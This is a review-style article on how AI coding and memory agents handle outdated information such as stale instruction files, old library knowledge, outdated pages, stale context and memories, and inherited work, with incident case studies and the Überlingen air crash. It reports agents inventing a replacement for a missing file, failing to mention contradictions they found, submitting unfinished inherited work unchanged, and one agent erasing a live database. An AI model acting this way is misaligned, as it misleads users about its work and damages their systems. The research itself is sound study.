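The researchers planted 22 small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them in Claude Code. The researchers either left the outdated line in place, corrected it or removed it, and kept everything else the same. With repeats, this gave 732 runs.

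| Outdated line | Used the old path: line left in place | Line corrected | Line removed | Bug fixed (left / corrected / removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 / 79 / 79 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 / 77 / 79 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 / 84 / 84 of 84 |

Whether agents used an outdated line depended largely on whether the task led them to it. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so the agents nearly always ran the old command. The cog bugs were close to the code that the outdated line described, but fixing them didn't require that code, so the line did no harm. In aghub, when the bug report mentioned only the general area, the agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function, Haiku looked there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even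 though the report gave Sonnet the function's current location.

The old folder was gone, so the test command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had shortened the output by passing it through a second program that shows only the first or last lines. That program succeeded, so the system reported success despite the error. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

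The text of the output did show the problem in Sonnet's runs, and the agents usually recovered quickly. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 reached the right place, typically within two more calls. On the test command, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls with the outdated line and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort that Mehtiyev and colleagues detected, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

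Removing the test command saved Sonnet no work over leaving it outdated, because Sonnet then had to find out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents without the line sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. These results qualify the advice to delete outdated files. Deleting a line is often better than leaving it wrong, but correcting it is better still, and deleting a whole file also removes whatever in it is still true.

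In the 732 runs, no agent corrected an instruction file or suggested correcting the outdated line. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the problem. Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report named the function, because it then usually found the problem while checking its repair. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet found the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it in its final reply. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the task was to fix a bug, but not mentioning the problem meant that the next agent would run the same useless command.

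This small study tested three lines of documentation on easy bugs, and both models came from one company. It does show that counting successful repairs can miss the effect of outdated documentation entirely. On four of the pyflow bugs, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical repairs, whether the line was outdated, corrected or missing.

The agents could also recover because the information they needed still existed elsewhere. Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by deleting files that contained values needed for a task. Claude Opus reported that it couldn't proceed in all 8 runs, Sonnet did so in 2 of 8, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did. Haiku invented a replacement for the missing file in 3 of 8 runs. An agent that works around every obstacle therefore does damage when the information is gone, even though the same behavior looks resourceful when a folder has only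 moved.

### Training that is older than the documents

What a model learned in training can also be the outdated cue. This often happens with software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that change from version to version. A model may have been trained on thousands of examples of the old version but have one page about the new version in its context.

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all too recent for the models to have learned in training. They described each change to the models and asked for a working example. On average, 75% of the examples adopted the change at least partly, but only 43% of those ran without errors. When the models also got the full documentation, 66% ran. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code against the documentation raised the share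 that ran by another 11 points, and the self-check helped more.

Outdated knowledge doesn't explain all of these failures. The changes included 97 completely new functions, which had no old version to remember. When models didn't take up a change, 42% of the errors were omissions and only 16% were uses of the old function. The models were old or small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

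Mohammadi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that memory interferes. They renamed parts of Pydantic, a popular library for checking data, and gave models the new names. When they changed 5 names, models used the new form correctly for 30% of them. When they changed 10 or 19, the share fell to 18%, and models often used the old and new names in the same file. When libraries were invented and the prompt contained the rules, models met at least 9 of 12 requirements in 299 of 300 trials. The tasks differed in other ways, but models seem able to follow unfamiliar documentation well and to have more trouble when it contradicts something they know.

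A model may not detect that it needs documentation. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models without tools and found that they largely ignored the library version specified in the question. Their accuracy fell for newer versions of functions that had changed, but hardly at all for functions that had stayed the same. A documentation tool doesn't help when a model is so confident in its outdated answer that it never uses the tool.

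Recent agents have the same problem when they choose which version of a library to use. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks that didn't mention libraries. In runs where the agent added the expected library, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a version setting that excluded the latest release 29% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time.

How often agents chose an old version varied by kind of library, almost entirely because of whether they looked the version up. Several standard installation commands fetch the latest version automatically, and agents that used them rarely got an old one. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs for software projects, has no such command. Both agents relied on memory for it and chose an old version in all 30 runs, for example version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. For Java libraries,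 Opus looked up the current version in 24 of 30 runs and chose an old version in 6, while DeepSeek looked it up in 14 and chose an old version in 19.

Looking up the latest version didn't always lead an agent to use it. DeepSeek twice consulted an outdated index, and once it saw the latest version but chose an older one "for predictability". An older version can be the right choice if the newest one doesn't work with the rest of the project. Agents sometimes chose one deliberately for this reason, so the 29% and 39% are not error rates. The runs with GitHub Actions are better evidence of outdated memory, because the agents didn't check and never chose an up-to-date version.

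Sharma and colleagues also built a program that checks each choice against the official list of releases and blocks old versions until the agent corrects them. With this program, Opus ended with the latest version in 93% of the runs in which it first chose an old one, and DeepSeek did so in 96%. This works well because an official list of releases exists, but no comparable list could show whether a team still wants to use print.

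### Outdated pages that contradict a correct answer

An agent that always trusted documents over its memory would handle new libraries better, but it would also believe outdated pages. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversed recommendations and rules from medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, US courts deferred to government agencies' interpretations of unclear laws until the Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024. The researchers first asked models for the current answer, then repeated the question with an outdated document.

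Outdated documents led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of the 83 medical answers it had initially got right. In four older open models, they overturned 66% to 91% of correct answers in medicine and 17% to 35% in software, depending on the model. These models also readily followed current medical documents, correcting at least 97% of their initial errors.

The rates for the open models come from a prompt that told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, and that instruction accounts for much of the effect. With a neutral prompt, an outdated medical document still overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 66% and 75%. A company that tells its assistant always to rely on the supplied documents may therefore make outdated documents more harmful.

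In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues used the same document but changed the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the old recommendation was valid on the earlier date but not the later one. An ideal reader would switch answers every time. When the prompt contained only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B gave the old answer 12 percentage points less often on the later date. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, the difference was 100 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference rose from 14 points to 94. Anyone who maintains documents for AI models can therefore help by marking what has been replaced and when.

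Outdated pages reduce accuracy less when a current page is also available. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks. It answered 71% correctly when it had only pages with the right information, and 65% when it also had outdated ones.

Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers also included pages that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the right page. It fell to 43% when they added invented claims and old pages with new dates, and to 34% when they also hid the web addresses.

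The model seems to have handled outdated pages partly by using their dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing their content, the model's accuracy fell by 7 points. Choosing the newest page is a good shortcut as long as the dates are accurate and every page answers the same question. But a website can put today's date on an old article, and a new page about record sales in one country can look like an update to a page about worldwide sales.

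## Tests with stale observations, old memories and leftover traces

When an agent opens a file, the contents usually stay in its context for the rest of the session, so they go out of date if the file changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent opens a settings file and reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because its context still contains the old threshold.

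In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used outdated paths to folders that no longer existed. The failures often looked like successes, but the agents nearly always recovered. When an agent uses an outdated threshold, nothing fails. People who reached for a shifted object could also see it the whole time, whereas an agent can't see changes to a file until it opens the file again.

### Files that change after the agent reads them

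To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues built ConcordBench, a set of 40 questions that each require facts from several documents. They put the documents in a folder and altered one or more of the necessary facts, such as a year or a name. As soon as an agent had read an altered passage, the test software restored the original. The folder was correct when the agent answered, but the agent's context still contained the false version. The agent could search and reopen files but couldn't run programs.

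| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A tool that showed the change | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All three models also answered every question correctly when nothing changed during the run, so the questions themselves weren't too hard.

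The notice gave only the file's name, so an agent that believed it still didn't know the new value. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reopened a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22, the notice came only when the agent was already trying to answer.

We can't infer much about the agents' judgement from the first row. They had no sign that anything had changed, and files rarely change seconds after somebody reads them, so reopening every file before every answer would usually be a waste. The second row is a better test, because a notice is strong evidence of a change and checking takes only one tool call. But the experiment was small and its timing was artificial. The restored facts were also mostly public knowledge, so models may have got some answers from training, which they couldn't do with a company's private settings.

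### Memories that later news has overtaken

Saved memories last longer than a session, and the evidence against them is often indirect. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later message invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work daily asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The user never mentions giving up cycling, but an assistant that remembers both messages shouldn't suggest a ride to work that week.

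In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the news concerns a different fact that has consequences for the old one, as with the broken leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). They then asked three kinds of question about each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models they tested without a separate memory system:

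| Kind of question | Cycling example | Correct when the news concerned the same fact | Correct when it concerned a different fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Request with an outdated assumption | Plan the upkeep of the bike the user rides every day | 30% | 14% |
| Open request | Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

It averaged 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%. When the news concerned the same fact, Qwen3.5-27B answered 76% of direct questions correctly but handled only 39% of the corresponding open requests correctly. Models can often identify a fact as outdated when asked about it, yet still make plans that rely on it.

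The low scores in the middle row are harder to interpret. If a user asks for help with a bike they ride every day, that request is the newest evidence about their cycling, and the leg may have healed. A good assistant would probably ask about the injury, but accepting the user's word isn't obviously a mistake. Some of the other inferences are also uncertain. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday.

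Chao and colleagues also tested memory systems, which save notes from conversations and retrieve those that seem relevant to a question. The best existing system, LightMem, averaged only 17.8% with the older model GPT-4o-mini. For open requests, it retrieved the new information in 68% of cases, but even then 79% of its answers failed. One reason is that LightMem kept both the old and new versions without choosing between them. When new information arrived, it found the matching old note in about 61% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

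### How much harm an old version does

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether an old note is harmful in itself or is just one more distraction. They used 74 questions about numbered statements and told the models that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced any older one it contradicted. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when given the current statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error was the outdated answer.

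The test favored the outdated statements, however, because many of them matched what the models knew from training, while the updates were invented. For example, an outdated statement attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, its real author, and the update attributed it to Thomas Kyd. The experiment shows that models can fail to use a correction they have been given, but the effect might be smaller with less surprising updates.

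Saved memories can also conflict with instructions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested such conflicts in 52 scenarios with three open models. In one scenario, a saved note gives an old server address for publishing an application, while a skill file requires a new one. Across the scenarios, the models did not always follow the same source. Moving the skill file closer to the task made models follow it more often in conflicts about facts and procedures, but less often in conflicts about format. In 89% of the 1,383 runs, the agent didn't tell the user about the contradiction.

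Pandey treats the two sources as having equal standing, which suits some of the scenarios better than others. An old server address is probably out of date. But another saved note forbids database changes without the user's approval, while the instructions in a skill file are to make them automatically. That note records a limit the user set, and an agent shouldn't drop it just because the skill file is newer.

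### Work left behind by another agent

Agents increasingly take over folders in which a person or another agent has already worked. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle work that looks finished but isn't. Three inexpensive models first attempted programming and system administration tasks. The researchers kept 198 results that the models submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Five other agents then received one of these results with the original request but no information about the earlier attempt.

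The table shows the programming tasks. The last column gives the share of failed runs in which exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the start.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from the earlier work | Failed runs with the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
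| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |

The agents did worse even though half of the inherited programs already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. They always inspected the earlier changes and never threw them away to start again. They also tended to edit only the files the earlier agent had changed. When a correct solution required changes to other files, agents made changes there in 41% to 48% of runs from a clean start, but in only 7% to 15% of runs from the earlier work. In one run, Gemini inspected the inherited code, ran the available tests, saw them all pass, and submitted the work without changing any files.

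Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents relied on the inherited work to decide what was left to do and didn't check it against the request. Part of the drop may instead come from the difficulty of finding an unknown fault in nearly correct code. But when the same agents started from scratch, they passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the inherited work failed, so starting again would usually have been better. The inherited work was wrong from the beginning rather than stale, so the experiment tests whether agents trust leftovers too much, but not whether they notice that something has changed.

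Agents can also trust good work too little. *FixedBench*, which Li and colleagues review, gave agents reports of already-fixed problems, and the agents often made unnecessary changes. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that took over correct work and damaged it when told falsely that it had caused a fault. They did this less often when the folder contained saved evidence that the work was correct.

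Agents sometimes find useful traces but don't use them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents could find them. In one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79% to 81% of runs but used them in only 37% to 50%. The researchers see this as a lack of curiosity about unexpected findings, though an agent might also have reason to distrust a ready-made answer that nobody had mentioned.

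There seem to be no published controlled tests of obsolete to-do comments, old notes in a project folder, or traces of earlier runs such as old logs. The reports in *FixedBench* come closest because they, like to-do comments, imply that something still needs doing. But the agents received those reports as their task, whereas they would come across a to-do comment during other work, so it is unclear whether they would act on an obsolete comment, ignore it or check it.

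### Time stamps

Adding a date to each record is the simplest remedy, and it works well if the model is given the dates. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Each memory store received the old and new versions in order, then retrieved records for a question about the present. The table shows how often the current version came first among those records and how often Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly from them.

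| How the store handled old versions | Current version first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 46% | 56% | 96% |
| Kept everything, with the newer of the two best matches first | 93% | 33% | 96% |
| Overwrote old versions that were worded similarly | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| Overwrote every old version | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Putting the newer record first seemed to improve the store greatly, but it lowered answer accuracy by 23 points compared with the plain store. The records had no dates, so nothing indicated to the model that the order of contradictory records was meaningful. When Murshed reversed the order, accuracy rose to 14 points above the plain store. When the records included years, keeping old versions made little difference.

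As with web pages, though, dates help only if they are right. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models that had to book a meeting room when a calendar entry gave room B and an outdated note gave room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note. But across 16 versions of the note, dating it later than the calendar entry made this model follow it 56 percentage points more often. The increase was 26 points for the smallest model. Dating the note just one day later than the entry was enough to have an effect.

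The larger models were probably misled because they read the dates correctly and the dates were false. False dates could easily arise by accident. If an agent writes a summary today from last month's notes, the summary carries today's date although its facts are a month old. A memory system should therefore store the date a fact was observed as well as the date it was saved.

### Re-reading and links to the source

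If the source still exists, an agent can reread it before acting, and then the age of its old copy doesn't matter. But the agent needs to know when rereading is worth the effort. Concord, the program that repaired the context in ConcordBench, solves this by linking each passage the agent has read to its source file and lines, and by storing a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. When an edit changes the fingerprint, Concord finds every affected passage. It updates the context directly for small changes. For larger ones, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reopen the file.

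In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used fewer tokens with Concord than when it had to recover on its own. It used about 503,000 tokens on the 40 tasks with Concord, 590,000 without any help, and 1,079,000 when it had to look up changes with a tool.

But the version Liu and colleagues tested detected only edits made through one editing tool, so it would have missed a change someone made in another program. It also didn't correct conclusions the agent had already drawn. If the agent in the shop example had already written "an order of 60 pays for shipping" in its plan, correcting the threshold wouldn't have corrected the plan.

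Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this by also linking memories to the conclusions that depend on them. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, for example, their system marks the old address as replaced and follows the links to restaurant tips and assumptions about commuting, which may also be wrong. The system made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best comparison system made 29.

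The tracing may have contributed little to that result. Without it, the system made 11 errors, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions from 3 to 50. Each case also involved only six old memories, so the model could see most of them at once and may have worked out the consequences itself. And the researchers supplied the links by hand, whereas a real system would have to find them.

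### Revising memories when news arrives

An agent often can't check a fact about a user by rereading a file. A memory system can instead compare each new piece of information with its old records and decide immediately which ones still hold. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that marks old records as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and also looks for records that the new information affects only indirectly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and outdated assumptions. On open requests, the score was only 32% when the new information concerned the same fact as the old record and 43% when it concerned a different one.

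To revise a record, the system has to recognize that the old and new versions concern the same fact. This resembles judging whether a flash and a sound have the same source. In StaleBench, Murshed made matching records harder to recognize by using short names in the later ones, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The store that overwrote similarly worded records then put the current version first for 51% of questions, down from 86%.

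A system can make the opposite mistake and delete good information. Murshed also tested a published method, ERASE, in which a model edits or deletes the stored facts closest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, ERASE supported correct answers to 98% of questions. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, it deleted facts about people whom the new information didn't mention, and the records it returned contained no version of 13% of the facts.

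Even a correct deletion may remove useful information, because people also ask about the past. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a system that rewrote old memories in place answered 42% of the historical questions correctly. Their own system, which marked old memories but kept the text, answered all of them correctly. Marking is therefore safer than overwriting, but only if the rest of the system uses the marks. Graphiti, a deployed memory system, correctly marked most outdated records, but its standard search did not use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid records first, correct answers rose from 59% to 89%.

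Unmarked copies cause similar problems. *Knowing the Store* (2026) reports that marking 35 overlooked duplicates reduced GPT-4.1 mini's outdated answers from 15% to 3%. The researchers used information about the right answers to find those duplicates, so the result shows the source of the problem, but a company couldn't use the method directly.

A model may plan around an old fact even when it has the new one. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) added a check after the model drafts its answer. Their program lists what has changed about the user and compares each change with the draft. This can catch a weekend plan that still assumes the user lives in Seattle, even if the plan never mentions where the user lives. On all 400 STALE scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% with retrieved memories alone and 74% with the full program. A version that saw all three questions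 about a scenario together scored 88%, but that score isn't comparable because an assistant normally gets one request at a time.

*TRACE* (2026) reports still higher scores for part of the benchmark. On 64 of the scenarios in which the news concerned a different fact, a Gemini model scored between 8% and 91%, depending on how the system managed its memories. These tests used systems of several agents, so the scores may not be comparable with the original ones either.

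Checking every draft makes some answers worse for users whose circumstances haven't changed. The full program by Sun and He rewrote 80% of answers in conversations without a conflict, mostly to add a question the user didn't need. A version that corrected outdated assumptions but left out these questions rewrote only 3% and still scored 72% on STALE.

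## Accidents and records from real use

In most of the controlled tests, researchers set up the conflicts, so the results can't show how often agents meet them in ordinary work. Repositories (the stored files and edit histories of software projects), recorded agent sessions and accident reports provide some evidence of this.

### How often instruction files go stale

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for outdated references in the instruction files of 356 public repositories, drawn at random from 4,420. They used DOCER, a program for checking ordinary documentation, which picks out anything in a file that looks like the name of a function, script or folder. It then searches for each name in the code from the day the file was added and in the current code, and flags the reference as stale if the name appears only in the old code.

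At least one reference was flagged in 82 repositories (23.0%). In one project, AGENTS.md still named a script that was no longer there. In another, CLAUDE.md named a function that the team had apparently renamed when rewriting the user interface.

Some flags were false alarms, because an ordinary English word matched something in the old code. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged references by hand and found that 32 (64%) were stale, 12 were not, and 6 were unclear. At least half of the affected repositories had only one flag, so if 64% of flags are right, the share of repositories with a genuine case could be as low as 15%. But the program also misses names that somebody added to the file later, and it misses outdated conventions if no name has disappeared, as when a project switches from decimal amounts to whole cents. Treude and Baltes therefore read the 23.0% as a sign that such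 checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

Even a precise rate wouldn't show how often agents encounter outdated lines. The program flagged only 1.27% of the 18,048 references it could check. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, an outdated line did no harm when the task didn't lead the agent to it.

Other researchers have counted the AI configuration files that nobody has changed since adding them. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found such files in 217 of them. Teams had never changed 73.8% of these files after adding them. The unchanged share was 58% among 6,145 files in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) and 50% among 155 AGENTS.md files in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025).

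These figures are easy to misread, because an unchanged file is still correct if nothing it describes has changed. Many of the files were also new, with a median age of about four months in the sample of 6,145, and the company study covered only about 14 months of history. Editing a file doesn't necessarily keep it correct either, since the outdated lines in pyflow, cog and aghub all remained after later edits.

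Configuration files may still do more good than harm even when they are rarely maintained. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied open-source projects that adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. After adoption, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in projects without configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. But the projects with files were also more popular and more active, so the difference could be due to more careful teams.

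Researchers can also use edit histories to measure how long a line was wrong. Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, a skill file still listed the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. Xu and Wu found this case along with the instruction in Codex CLI's repository that was out of date for 24 days. Both projects are large and busy, so active maintenance doesn't prevent the problem. The typical stale line probably lasts longer than these did, because researchers can measure the full period only when somebody has corrected the line.

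### What agents read at work

An outdated file affects an agent only if the agent reads it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, published in August 2026, used records of 557 coding sessions that developers voluntarily shared. The records contained 3,033 interactions with documentation, including reading, searching, editing and creating files.

| Kind of document | Share of interactions |
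|---|---|
| Instruction files, including skill files | 35.4% |
| Agents' working notes, such as plans and logs | 25.1% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% |
| Configuration | 6.8% |
| README files | 6.5% |
| API references, which describe how to call a piece of software | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 15.0% |

The top two rows add up to 60.5%, so most interactions were with files that exist because of agents. The sample overrepresented sessions with less common agents, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 55%. For reading and searching alone, the corrected share is about half. But the count leaves out instruction files that the software loads automatically at the start of a session, so agents see these files more often than the table suggests.

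The working notes are relevant because they are traces of earlier work. Agents read or searched them 382 times and wrote or edited them 367 times. Agents therefore regularly work from old notes, although the records don't show how many were out of date. The 25.1% figure is provisional because a language model categorized most of the ambiguous files and no person checked its labels.

The researchers found no explicit check of code against documentation in these sessions, but they could see only the agents' tool calls and may have missed some. An agent that opened CLAUDE.md, then opened inventory.py and compared the two in its reasoning would have left a record of two ordinary reads. In 75 cases, an agent read a document and then opened or edited what the document described, and some of these may have been comparisons. Checking code against a document also treats the document as the standard,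 so an agent can catch a stale line only if it considers that the document might be wrong.

After 2,034 failed tests, failed builds and tool errors, agents turned first to reading code in 31% of cases and to documentation in 5%. So when something visibly breaks, agents look at the project itself much more often than at descriptions of it. This fits the controlled tests, where agents usually recovered from a missing folder but followed an outdated convention that caused no error.

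The study also covered 33,097 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, from coding agents. In 2,516 of them, the first code change and the first documentation change came at different steps and in a clear order. Code came first in 83% of these. Agents changed the instruction file AGENTS.md in 692 pull requests and CLAUDE.md in 362. So agents edit instruction files in real projects, though none did so in the 732 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues. The counts don't separate corrections of old lines from additions of new ones.

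### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices and account information for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes Financial Times and CNBC reports based on internal documents. A document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern dating back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged in a note to staff that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

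Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the outages. According to its statement, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and in that one an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon blames the scale of the damage on its own systems, which let a user's error spread further than it should have.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has arguably made an AI-assisted change. They differ on whether this was a single case or part of a pattern. Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of AI tools that it wants its engineers to use. But a phrase in a draft doesn't establish what caused each outage, and Amazon points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. Amazon's statement doesn't specify which incident involved the wiki, so the old page can't be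 linked to the six-hour outage.

Amazon says a person acted on the advice, whereas in the controlled tests agents changed the files themselves. The engineer may have had less chance to notice the problem than someone reading the wiki directly, because a new answer doesn't look old even if its source is. Amazon doesn't quote the advice or say whether the tool named its source, so it is unclear whether the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool. It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent, because Roytburg quotes Amazon's statement with the word "agent", while the version on Amazon's website has "AI tool".

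*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case in which an agent acted more directly. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to delete and erased the site's database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff and wrote that he had relied too much on the agent. The cause was false information about what existed, but Nolan's account doesn't establish that any of that information had once been correct.

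Incident databases can lose such distinctions. The OECD entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* has an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to AI-assisted code and omits Amazon's denial. Anyone counting cases from that summary would classify this one as faulty code and miss the outdated wiki. Even accurate entries wouldn't give a rate of harm, because they leave out the times people followed advice from an old page and nothing went wrong.

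### Opposite orders over Überlingen

People have also had to choose between contradictory instructions when a mistake could be fatal. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet, controlled by the same air traffic centre in Zurich.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The timeline comes from *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

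| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew about traffic to their right at 36,000 feet |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
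| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. They had already started to descend, and they continued. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction.

The controller's information was also out of date. When he said the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it had been descending for about 15 seconds. He also said it was on the Tupolev's right, when it was on the left.

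BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, identifies two immediate causes. The controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. The controller was also working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had switched off a visual warning on his radar display. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by telephone.

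The crews were also working from different rules. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller and described TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but pilots were also supposed to follow it against a controller's orders. Each crew could therefore settle the conflict, but they settled it differently and both descended.

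The 1997 training objectives of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, already included a better rule, that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow TCAS (ICAO, 2002). Five years later, the Tupolev's manual still didn't include it. A similar conflict had also already caused injuries in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and ordered the wrong aircraft to descend. Its crew followed the controller's instruction instead of TCAS, and nine people were seriously injured when the aircraft swerved to avoid a collision.

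In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller orders, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003, and EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organization, quotes the resulting rule that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over.

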